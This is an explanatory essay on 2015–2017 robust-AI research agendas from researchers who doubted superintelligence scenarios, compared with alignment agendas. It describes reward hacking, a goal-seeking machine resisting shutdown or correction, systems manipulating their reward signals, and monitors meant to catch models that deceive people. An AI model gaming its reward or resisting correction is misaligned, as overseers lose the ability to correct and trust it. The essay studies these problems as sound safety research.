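# Robust AI agendas of 2015 to 2017 from senior researchers who doubted superintelligence scenarios

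## Who called for robust AI in 2015 to 2017, and what they were answering

A robust AI agenda is a research programme to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave acceptably when their models of the world are wrong or incomplete. Between 2015 and 2017, two senior computer scientists in particular pressed for one: Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. At the time, there was a public argument over whether machines far more intelligent than people might one day escape control and destroy humanity. Dietterich and Horvitz thought this improbable and worried more about the AI that companies were about to put into cars, operating theatres and power grids, where even a fairly unintelligent system could kill someone.

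Most of the doubters played down the superintelligence scenarios rather than rejecting them. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, judged the risk of losing control of machine intelligence to be "very small and far in the future", but told computer scientists to keep investigating it. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, called Musk alarmist in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. He said the problem needed no immediate attention, partly because he expected safety researchers to have worked out the safeguards in time. Others dismissed the idea outright. One expert quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic.

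### The book and the warnings

Much of the argument went back to *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. He argued that machines could go from human-level to superintelligent quickly, because they might take over designing their successors (an "intelligence explosion"). Such a system would pursue whatever goal its makers gave it, and if they specified the goal badly, they might be unable to correct it later. He used the term "control problem" for the task of keeping such a system in check.

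Bostrom's own summary a year later, *A Difficult Topic* (2015), is more guarded than his reputation suggests. He wrote that machines were still very bad at thinking outside narrow domains, that there was little information about when superintelligence would arrive, and that it could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He allowed that the control problem might have an easy solution. He wanted to recruit mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists early, so that they would be in place once the nature of the problem became clearer.

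The warnings that reached the newspapers had fewer qualifications. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that AI could spell the end for humanity, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had spoken of "a dangerous outcome", as reported in ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*. Bill Gates also expressed concern in late January 2015 while answering questions on Reddit. In Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), the writer sided with the researchers and welcomed Gates to "the A.I. panic of 2015".

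Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) replied publicly that same week in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post of 26 January. They noted that "several luminaries" had spoken of a threat to humanity, and contrasted this with the AI that people already used every day in route planning, web search and hospitals. They remarked mildly that new technologies naturally bring new anxieties. In October they expanded the case in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, a Viewpoint article in the journal *Communications of the ACM*. There they pointed out that the prominent people who worried about human survival came mostly from outside computer science, and they asked colleagues to concentrate on five nearer classes of risk, from software bugs to economic disruption.

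### The open letter of January 2015

By then both men had signed an open letter alongside the people they were answering. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had held a private conference of AI researchers, lawyers, economists and risk specialists, with money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The letter followed the conference, according to *The future of artificial intelligence* by CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) is dated 11 January and reports over 70 initial signatories.

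The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is short and rather bland. The signatories recommend more research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are "robust and beneficial", and explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They attached a longer list of research topics, from economics and law to computer security and formal methods. The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", and its strongest term for what might go wrong is "pitfalls".

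That wording allowed people who agreed on very little else to sign. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and took Bostrom's problem seriously, heads the list. Dietterich, Horvitz and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed, as did Bostrom, Musk, Hawking and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on the control problem for years. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wanted the research done, but poor evidence of how likely that person thought a catastrophe was. Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* again in *AI Magazine* at the end of the year, as a letter to the editor.

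After the letter, Musk gave the Institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme, as Galef (2015) announced in the *January 2015 Newsletter*. One of the projects the Institute chose was Dietterich's, on detecting and explaining anomalies. The recommended grant was $200,000, according to Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*. Musk's gift therefore funded part of the robust AI agenda, even though Dietterich, its leading advocate, was trying to calm Musk's alarm about AI.

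### Doubters with a programme, and doubters without one

Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from 2014 to 2016. The warnings came during his term, so answering them was partly a duty of his office. He was a pioneer of machine learning who had been at Oregon State since 1985, and much of his work served ecology. When Neumann (2019), in *AI Profiles*, asked for his favourite film about AI, he chose *2001: A Space Odyssey*, because the computer HAL achieves the objective its creators programmed, killing the crew as a side effect, and never "goes rogue". Bostrom had a similar worry about misspecified goals, which produce results their authors did not want when followed literally, but Dietterich thought this could happen without a superintelligence.

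Horvitz had been AAAI president before him, in 2008 and 2009. By autumn 2015, Horvitz was a technical fellow at Microsoft and managing director of its Redmond research lab, as Linn notes in *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here's what researchers are doing*.

Oren Etzioni, who had left a professorship at the University of Washington to run the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is harder to place. He signed the open letter but mostly argued against the alarm. He complained about press coverage and about Bostrom by name, and cited his own survey to show that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. MIT Technology Review published a rebuttal, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Yet Etzioni told the magazine Inverse that Bostrom's kind of investigation "has merit" so long as people think in rational terms and on rational timescales.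 He directed his criticism there at Musk, who in his view used "literally religious imagery" to attack the field.

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain project, and Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, mainly voiced doubt about superintelligence scenarios. Marginal Revolution counted Ng, like LeCun, among the experts who thought the fears misplaced, and Domingos made a similar case to general readers in his book *The Master Algorithm* (2015). Neither man paired his doubts with a robustness research programme like the one Dietterich and Horvitz drew up. But both men were still connected to that agenda. Dietterich thanked Domingos, along with Russell and Horvitz, for suggestions on its fullest statement, and Ng had served on the panel from which part of it came. Doubters also met with people who were worried. LeCun and Etzioni joined Bostrom and Musk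 at a private meeting that the Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar in California in early 2017, which The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) describes.

### Older than the alarm

Horvitz (2008) made the central point six years before Bostrom's book. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, his presidential address to AAAI, he urged the field to move past "closed-world" methods, which assume that the designer has listed everything that matters, as on a chessboard. He wanted agents that could prosper even though their sensing, reasoning and representation of the world would always be incomplete. He was responding to a limitation in his own field's methods, and his argument did not depend on superintelligence.

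He also commissioned the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures of 2008 to 2009, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the two chairs, Dietterich, Etzioni and Ng. After months of e-mail and telephone calls, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. That July, Dietterich and five other panellists presented the deliberations at IJCAI, an international AI conference.

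*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report, summarizes the conclusions of three subgroups. Members of the first, on pace and control, were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control, and suggested that scientists tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were. The panel still saw value in research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", and some members wanted technical work to clarify what "intelligence explosion" meant. The second subgroup considered nearer-term problems: privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning and uncertainty, smooth transitions between automated reasoning and human control, and criminals or hostile governments using AI-equipped malware. The third dealt with law and ethics, including who pays when an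 autonomous system causes costly, unforeseen damage.

The panel had already outlined most of what Dietterich and Horvitz asked for in 2015. Its scepticism, however, deserves less weight than its authority suggests. Horvitz and Selman reported that scientists felt comfortable about the radical scenarios, without giving the scientists' reasons. They also relied on the pace of the field, which AI researchers at the time openly called somewhat disappointing, and that pace later changed. In his undated slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. About five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". But in October 2015 his co-chair, Horvitz, writing with Dietterich, still found "surprisingly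 little progress" towards general intelligence.

Horvitz continued the panel's work through a series of studies at Stanford meant to last a century. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the project's origin to the panel. He later gave a talk under nearly the same title as his 2008 address, and the summary in Data & Society's *AI in the Open World* did list "runaway AI" among the concerns, alongside biased data, opaque reasoning and failures of automation in the open world.

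### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and the sofa on the road

A self-driving car might have a vision system that has learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object. If a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, the car's software cannot tell whether she will step out, but its model includes that possibility, so it can assign a probability and slow down accordingly. Her next step is a known unknown, an uncertain aspect of the world that a system represents and can reason about. If a sofa then falls off a lorry ahead, and sofas are not among the thousand kinds, the sofa is an unknown unknown, an aspect of the world that the model leaves out altogether.

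The car will not detect that the sofa is unfamiliar, because the usual way of training a classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class. Every image falls in some region, so the classifier labels the sofa as one of the thousand classes it was trained on. Researchers use the term "open category problem" for cases where a classifier trained on a fixed list of classes is given objects that belong to none of them.

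Dietterich's preferred remedy was anomaly detection, which means scoring how unusual an input is compared with the training data, so that the system can stop or ask for help. In the scheme described in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), the printed version of his February 2016 presidential address, a detector computes an anomaly score A(x) for each input x. If A(x) is greater than a chosen threshold τ, the system rejects the input as unfamiliar; otherwise the classifier answers as usual. After a rejection, the car carries out a safety action fixed in advance, such as slowing down and pulling over. Whether that action is safe depends on circumstances. Kumar points out that if the strange object is a blanket of snow on an icy road, hard braking may cause a crash. The best general advice Dietterich could offer was to take energy out of the system.

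If the engineers set the threshold τ low, the car pulls over for ordinary traffic, and the false alarm rate (the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as new) rises. If they set it high, the car fails to flag sofas as new, and the missed alarm rate (the share of new inputs wrongly accepted as familiar) rises.

Could the designers not simply add sofas to the list? They could, but the list has no end. Dietterich recalled an old puzzle in AI, the qualification problem: nobody can write down every condition that must hold for an action to work. A car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, and it also needs there to be no potato in the tailpipe. The ramification problem is the same difficulty at the other end, since nobody can list all the consequences of an action either. And a complete model would be a bad bargain even if someone could build it. Dietterich summarised learning theory in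 a rough formula,

error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ training data size,

so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data before its predictions were any good. Every AI system, he concluded, will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world.

Dietterich used this idea to divide the history of AI into three periods. In the period of the known knowns, from 1958 to 1984, researchers worked on theorem proving, chess and toy worlds of blocks. A chess program has complete information about the board, so any uncertainty about the best move comes only from unfinished search. The period of the known unknowns, which he dated "from 1980 to the present", began with problems like medical diagnosis, where a doctor must infer the disease from symptoms. Judea Pearl and others supplied practical ways to do this by naming the uncertain variables, defining a joint probability distribution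 over them, and updating it with observations. That period was still under way when Dietterich announced the third, the period of the unknown unknowns.

This account is a little convenient as history, since it puts the speaker's own research at the front of the field, and Horvitz had asked for much the same thing eight years earlier. It is more accurate as a description of a change in method. In the second period, the ideal system maximised expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and that calculation is only as good as the list of outcomes. In the summary of Dietterich's grant project, as Kumar reproduces it, his team proposed that the system first make sure its actions avoid unsafe outcomes, asking people for help where necessary, and only then maximise utility.

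## The written agendas compared with those of alignment researchers

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than their overseers. Most alignment researchers would have welcomed Dietterich's rule that a system should make its actions safe before making them useful. Between January 2015 and June 2016, alignment researchers and the senior researchers who doubted superintelligence scenarios published four research agendas between them, and their lists of problems overlap a great deal. They differ mainly over what happens as machines become more capable, especially over instructions that go wrong when a machine follows them literally.

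### Five classes of risk

In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz sorted the near-term dangers into bugs, cyberattack, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", shared autonomy and socioeconomic effects. They proposed remedies for the first four, some in much more detail than others.

Bugs in ordinary software have already cost lives, so engineers who write software for autopilots and spacecraft test and validate it carefully. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted the same discipline for AI. This is harder when a system learns its behaviour from data, because nobody has written down the rules, and it is difficult to guarantee that the system will behave properly. A car or a household robot will also sooner or later encounter a situation that nobody tested. For such cases they suggested a monitoring layer, a second process that continually checks whether the system's behaviour fits the designers'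 core intentions and intervenes or raises an alarm if it does not. Researchers were already building monitors of this kind for robots.

The most ambitious proposal in Dietterich and Horvitz's article is a monitor that checks a system's behaviour against its designers' intentions, and they gave it only a few sentences. Such a monitor needs those intentions in a form it can compute with. "Stay under the speed limit" is easy to encode, but unforeseen situations call for rules like "do nothing the designers would have objected to", which are hard to encode.

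Cyberattackers can exploit AI software like any other software, but they could also attack it in new ways, by tampering with its training data or with the preferences and trade-offs in its utility model, the part that scores possible outcomes. Dietterich and Horvitz also hoped to use AI for defence. Machine learning can detect the fingerprints of malware, and a monitoring layer that looks for faults can also detect abnormal internal behaviour that reveals an intruder. They wrote that we must be confident AI can survive a large-scale attack before anyone puts it in control of high-stakes decisions.

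The third class is named after "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. In the modern version, a passenger tells a self-driving car to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" and the car drives at 125 mph. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted the system to work out what people mean by considering whether most people would judge the behaviour normal or reasonable. When in doubt, it should stop and ask.

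In shared autonomy, control of a task passes between a person and a machine. The two men were enthusiastic about it and cited Foldit, an online game whose players, working with computers, solved the structure of a retroviral protein in three weeks. Handing control to a person who has not been paying close attention is dangerous because that person has no clear picture of the situation, and airline accidents have happened this way. They proposed software that predicts when a person will need to take over and supplies the critical information.

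They proposed no engineering work on socioeconomic effects. They thought automation was at least partly responsible for the widening gap between output per head and median wages, and they passed the question to economists and policymakers.

Outside the five classes, they also described how an autonomous system could cause disaster without being superintelligent. Without careful oversight and failsafes, a system could do great harm if it had access to machines that synthesise biologically active molecules, to a large part of the financial markets, or to major weapons. Such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

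### Five aspects of robustness, eight ideas and a treaty

Four months later, in his presidential address, Dietterich gave a different list of five. He argued that high-stakes systems must be robust to mistakes by their human operators, misspecified goals, cyberattack, errors in their models of the world, and aspects of the world that the models leave out. This list omits economics and reduces shared autonomy to operator error. He devoted the rest of the address to the last two items. The unmodelled aspects of the world interested him most, because unknown unknowns would remain even if engineers solved everything else.

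AI researchers usually state an objective and search for the solution that scores best. Dietterich considered this approach inherently fragile because it assumes that the objective is correct. The best-scoring solution also tends to lie at the edge of what the constraints allow, where the model is most likely to be wrong. He pointed out that living things survive with incomplete and inaccurate models because they have redundant parts (two copies of most genes, several metabolic pathways to the same molecule), vary from one individual to the next, and spread out in space.

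He then listed eight ideas that AI researchers were already pursuing. Four deal with known unknowns:

1. Robust optimisation: choose the plan that does best against a budgeted adversary, an imagined opponent who may worsen the model's assumptions, but only up to a fixed total amount.
2. Regularisation: penalise complexity during training, so that the model does not simply memorise its examples.
3. Risk-sensitive objectives: maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst fixed fraction of outcomes, instead of the average over all of them.
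4. Robust inference: reason with a range of possible probability distributions, and prefer a diagnosis that further tests would not overturn.

The other four deal with unknown unknowns:

5. Detecting model failures: notice that an input, or a run of recent inputs, no longer resembles the training data.
6. Causal models: learn what causes what, because causal knowledge transfers to new settings better than correlation does.
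7. Portfolios: keep several methods for the same job, so that another can succeed where one fails.
8. Expanding the model: give the system more knowledge of the world, and keep testing it, since every addition may bring in an error.

The eight approaches were at very different stages of development. Nearly everyone who trained a model already used regularisation. Portfolios had worked well in one niche. SATzilla, which chooses among several solvers for logic problems, solved 92 percent of 1,490 problems within 20 minutes each, while the best single solver managed 80 percent. But a logic solver can verify a correct answer when it finds one, and Dietterich noted that learned classifiers cannot. He most wanted a system that understands one thing in several ways, but he could offer only a research direction for building it. To show what was missing, he gave a program's caption for a photograph,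 "a black and white cat is sitting on a chair", and remarked that the program did not know whose chair it was or that the owner would soon want it back.

Dietterich made one non-technical demand, which was that nobody should deploy autonomous weapons until someone could give strong guarantees for the robot and its human operators together. He wrote that a treaty banning these weapons would be "a safer course for humanity to follow". For cars, surgical robots, automated trading and power grids, he asked instead for more robust AI. He acknowledged the claim that robots, free of stress and emotion, might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. But he objected that autonomous weapons might act too fast for human commanders to follow, and that one flaw, copied across an entire robot force, could send all of it against the wrong targets.

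### Etzioni's rules

Oren Etzioni approached the subject through law. *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni, 2017), an opinion piece published in The New York Times in September 2017, offered three rules that he described as "sound but far from complete". As listed in Design World, the rules are that an AI system must be subject to every law that applies to its human operator, must clearly disclose that it is not human, and may not keep or disclose confidential information without explicit approval from the source.

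Etzioni drew on Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics of 1942. Those laws instruct a robot, which has to understand what counts as harming a human being, whereas Etzioni's first rule holds the system's owner or maker responsible through the courts. If a car runs a red light, one of them is liable, whatever the software's objective was. He wanted governments to regulate tangible effects, such as the safety of autonomous vehicles, rather than the "amorphous" field of AI. He also said in passing that he disagreed with Musk about how fast AI was progressing and where it would lead.

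A year earlier he had proposed something closer to the monitoring layer. UW CSE's *We need “AI guardians” that adhere to human law and values* (2016), a notice from the University of Washington's computer science department, summarises an article he wrote with his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. They wanted separate AI systems to oversee the working ones and keep them within the law and ethical norms, much as accountants oversee businesses. The guardians have the same weakness as the monitoring layer, because someone must first put the norms into a form a machine can check.

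Russell and his co-authors cited Bill Hibbard's writing on AI safety in their research priorities. Hibbard sent the newspaper a reply, which it did not print. Hibbard (2017), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, called the first two rules "good as far as they go" and the third the most important. But he argued that people will get the benefits of AI only if it has full information about them and everyone they deal with, which is hard to reconcile with a rule about confidentiality. The rules have another limitation for the robust AI agenda. They give companies a reason to build safer systems but don't specify how engineers can do so, for example how to make a car detect a sofa.

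### What alignment researchers asked for

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the list of topics for the Future of Life Institute's open letter. They thanked Dietterich and Horvitz for feedback, and the first half of the list is close to what those two might have written themselves. It begins with jobs, liability law, privacy and weapons. Dietterich went further on weapons than Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, who only raised questions, such as whether a ban could define autonomy precisely and whether anyone could enforce it.

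They then divided robustness into four problems. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means ensuring that a system with those properties does nothing unwanted ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means keeping out intruders. Control means being able to intervene after the system has started ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

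A proof about a system has the form

environment satisfies φ ⇒ behaviour satisfies ψ,

where φ stands for the assumptions about the world and ψ for the requirements. A system with a flawless proof can therefore fail in two ways. If φ is false, the proof promises nothing. This is Dietterich's problem, since a car whose designers left out sofas has a false φ. Or ψ may be the wrong requirement. Suppose that someone asks a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot is able to empty its own container. It will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. Asking for a clean floor would have been better, but no proof can establish that ψ is the right requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with.

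In the second half, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark went through the same four headings for machines that might surpass people at most mental tasks. They did not claim that such machines were likely, but argued that a non-negligible chance justified a modest research effort, as a small risk of fire justifies home insurance. Under verification, they asked how to vouch for a system that rewrites itself many times, and noted that Gödel's incompleteness theorem blocks the obvious method, in which each version proves its equally powerful successor sound. Under security, they considered containers for a system whose own goals might be dangerous. Under control, they pointed out that a machine pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. A system that does not resist shutdown or alteration is called "corrigible". Dietterich and Horvitz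 covered little of the material in this second half.

In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, dropped the second half almost entirely. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They thought that nobody needed to invoke superintelligence to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Dietterich could have written that himself. They illustrated five problems with a robot that cleans an office:

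- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a lost telephone, and it cannot ask a person about every object.
- Safe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and puts the wet mop into an electrical socket.
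- Distributional shift: having learned its trade on factory floors, it uses harsh chemicals in an office, or washes somebody's pet with soap.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. In scalable oversight, the designers have the right objective but cannot practically consult it often. Unsafe exploration and failures under distributional shift can arise even with a correct objective, when the machine has learned from too little data or the wrong data.

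Amodei and colleagues treated distributional shift much as Dietterich's agenda did, but in different notation. A model trains on one distribution of data, p₀, and then has to work on another, p*. They wanted it to perform well on p* much of the time and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. They listed anomaly detection among the relevant tools. They were also wary of the common assumption that p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x), meaning that the right answer y for a given input x stays the same even if some inputs become more or less frequent. Nobody can test this assumption with few or no labelled examples from the new setting, and if it is false the system may fail without any sign of trouble.

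### Problem by problem

| Problem | *Rise of Concerns About AI* | Dietterich | Russell, Dewey and Tegmark | Amodei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Yes, as "unforeseen situations" | Yes, the main concern | Yes, under validity | Yes, one of the five problems |
| Misspecified goals | Yes, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" | Named, then set aside | Yes, under validity | Yes, two of the five problems |
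| Security | Yes | Named, then set aside | Yes | Left to others |
| Verification | Yes, under bugs | In passing | Yes | In passing |
| Human oversight | Yes, mostly handovers | As operator error, and for weapons | Yes, under control | Yes, mostly during training |
| Correctability | Briefly: stay open to feedback | No | Yes, as corrigibility | In passing |
| Self-improvement | Doubted, but worth study | No | Yes | Not among the five problems |

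The table does not reliably show who believed superintelligence was dangerous. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark covered every topic, but Amodei and colleagues wrote almost as little as Dietterich about correctability and self-improvement, the topics people most associate with fear of superintelligence. Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's five co-authors, had nevertheless already written separately about how people might control AI.

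Agendas that share a row can still address different problems. For Horvitz, human oversight mostly meant the moments when a driver or pilot takes over. Amodei and colleagues worried about how little human attention is available while a system learns. They proposed experiments in which a learning agent sees its reward in only 10 percent of its practice runs, chosen at random, and has to rely in the rest on signals that are easier to observe. A cleaning robot might learn that visible dirt usually predicts a bad review. Progress on this problem would not make handovers to a drowsy driver any safer, or vice versa.

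The camps also shared the unsolved problem of keeping a system safe when its designers cannot foresee everything that could go wrong. When Dietterich's car meets something unfamiliar, it takes a safety action that its designers chose in advance. Amodei and colleagues described a similar case, a helicopter that climbs automatically whenever it comes too close to the ground. They wrote that this approach works when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but they doubted that anyone could list everything that could go wrong with a system that runs a power grid.

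### The car to the airport

Suppose the airport is 30 miles away. The drive takes 30 minutes at 60 mph and a little over 14 at 125 mph. If only travel time counts, speeding saves nearly 16 minutes and there is no penalty for endangering pedestrians, so driving flat out is the correct way to fulfil the passenger's request. This also illustrates Dietterich's point about optimisation, because the car speeds up until it reaches the only limit left, the power of its engine.

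The designers could add the speed limit as a constraint, but the car might then save time by running red lights or cutting across a pavement, and each of these would need its own rule. Amodei and colleagues described the same problem with a robot that might break a vase. A designer can penalise breaking the vase, but the room is full of other things to break. The designer wants the robot to do the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They considered limiting how much the robot could change its surroundings, compared with what would have happened had it done nothing. But they pointed out that doing nothing can be harmful if the robot is carrying a heavy box, and the same is true of a car in the fast lane.

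Dietterich and Horvitz proposed a simpler fix, in which the car considers whether most people would find its driving reasonable. It would then refuse to drive at 125 mph, run the red light or drive on the pavement without needing a separate rule for each. They added that misinstruction "is not a new problem" and that any system dealing with people has to reason about what they intend. In the address, Dietterich used almost the same command ("Get to the airport as soon as possible") and classed it as a particularly serious form of human error. In both texts, somebody gives a bad order to a finished machine.

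Alignment researchers located the error earlier, in the objective that shapes the machine during training. Understanding what people intend helps only if the machine is already trying to do it. If designers train the car on passengers' ratings, it may learn a great deal about what passengers want, but it may also learn that a sleeping passenger does not mark it down for speeding. The cleaning robot could similarly sweep the mess under the rug. Better knowledge of people makes such tricks easier. Dietterich and Horvitz's remedy is incomplete because they did not explain how designers would train a system to act on its understanding of intent.

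Alignment researchers generally expected the problem to grow with capability. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thought it likely that very capable and general systems would try to manipulate or directly control their own reward signals. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments became more complex, for several reasons. A more complex agent has more ways to exploit its reward, just as a larger program has more bugs. An agent may also need to be sophisticated before it can hack its reward dangerously. Finally, a measure that ordinarily tracks success can stop tracking it when an agent optimizes for it, an effect that economists call Goodhart's law. For example, a robot that uses more bleach has ordinarily cleaned more, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

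These are good reasons, but in 2016 the evidence behind them was thin. Amodei and colleagues cited a genetic algorithm that was supposed to evolve a circuit to keep time but instead evolved a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. They also mentioned learning agents that exploit glitches to win video games. These cases show that the problem is real, but they do not show a trend. They also support Dietterich and Horvitz's remark that the problem is not new, since the systems involved were simple. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that the problem might not occur in the simple systems of the day, or that engineers could often correct it without much harm.

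Capability can also help, because a machine that understands language better is less likely to misread "as quickly as possible". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark accepted that more capable systems might make harder methods of conveying human values workable. A more capable machine is therefore better both at grasping what people want and at exploiting any gap between that and its objective. None of the four documents settles which effect is stronger.

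The two camps' written agendas do differ, but less than their public quarrel suggested. Dietterich and Horvitz did not discuss whether misspecified goals become easier or harder to handle as systems grow more capable. They even remarked that many stories of out-of-control superintelligences are variations on the airport car example. Alignment researchers had the stronger argument because they described mechanisms by which the problem could get worse, though they did not yet have measurements to support it.

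The two groups also differed on how they treated correction of AI systems. Dietterich and Horvitz required that a system "always be open for feedback", and seemed to treat this openness as a feature that engineers could install. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark explained why a goal-seeking machine might lose it, because feedback can change the machine's goal, and a machine that accepts a new goal will not achieve the old one.

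### A grant, a colloquium and a workshop

The two camps were also working together. Dietterich's $200,000 grant came from the open letter's sponsors, and its research plan overlaps with theirs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, his team planned to work first on classifiers. They started from conformal prediction, in which a classifier gives a set of possible labels that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. They wanted to add anomaly scores so that the method could handle objects of unknown kinds. For systems that learn by acting, they planned algorithms that reduce the risk from unknown unknowns. In both cases the system should observe as many variables as it can, partly to detect "unknown side-effects of actions". A robot built on that principle would observe the vase, but to avoid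 breaking it, the robot would also need something like the penalties that Amodei and colleagues discussed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held a colloquium series on robust and beneficial AI from 27 May to 17 June 2016. Kumar records that Dietterich gave the overview talk at the series' workshop on transparency, and also lists a talk by Dietterich and Alan Fern, "Toward Explainable Uncertainty". Transparency was a natural shared interest, because operators need to see a system's internal reasoning to know why a car has pulled over, and alignment researchers need to see it to know what the system is trying to achieve. The workshop was about how far researchers could expose that reasoning without making the system less capable.

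Some of the same topics came up on 23 June at Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Participants discussed how to protect classifiers from attacks on their training and test data, how to train agents that avoid bad outcomes even when their models may be wrong, and how to guarantee that a learned policy meets a formal specification. They also discussed appointing a "red team" to corrupt the data deliberately and see what fails. Dietterich thought a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions. He was not a neutral observer, but a citation in his own address gives his view some support. When he printed the address the following year, he cited work on unfamiliar categories by Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote *Concrete Problems* with five others. Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, also had a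 grant from the same programme, for a summer school.

Researchers could take part in these events without agreeing about superintelligence. They met to discuss attacks, unfamiliar data, formal guarantees and transparency, all of which they could study on existing systems. Kumar described the workshops without mentioning corrigibility or self-improvement.

### The later agendas

Researchers soon turned the 2016 list into tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a collection of small simulated environments, several of which cover side effects, reward gaming, distributional shift and safe exploration. After some tuning, two standard learning algorithms became quite good at collecting the reward they observed, but failed the tests in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted. This was to be expected, because neither algorithm has a built-in way of inferring what designers want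 but have not specified. The result supports the point about the airport car, that an agent can learn its objective well and still do the wrong thing. It does not show how often this happens outside tests built to expose it.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presented a revised agenda for machine learning (ML) five years after *Concrete Problems*, and named that paper and the 2015 priorities as forerunners. Steinhardt and John Schulman worked on both *Concrete Problems* and the new paper, and its four authors thanked Dietterich for his comments. They divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. They left policy, privacy, fairness and ethics to neighbouring fields, which they said they strongly supported.

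Much of the first two areas, robustness and monitoring, continues Dietterich's work. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about robustness to "unknown unknowns" and rare events. Their example was a stop sign, which may be tilted, half hidden or printed on a shirt. A traffic officer may also be holding it upside down, in which case the car should ignore it. For monitoring, they asked for anomaly detectors that catch most hazards with a low false alarm rate, because operators who hear too many alarms stop responding to them. They also took up an argument from Dietterich's later writing that organisations that specialise in avoiding catastrophe should run dangerous AI, as they do nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers.

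The two traditions merge in the third area, alignment, where misspecified goals are discussed as "proxy gaming". For example, one neural network may learn to predict human approval while another learns to maximise that prediction. The second is then rewarded for finding any error in the first, which is also what an attacker tries to do. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore regarded better robustness as part of the solution. Dietterich had meant anomaly detectors for strange objects on the road or in a stream sample, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues wanted them to help spot models that deceive people or behave in unexpected ways.

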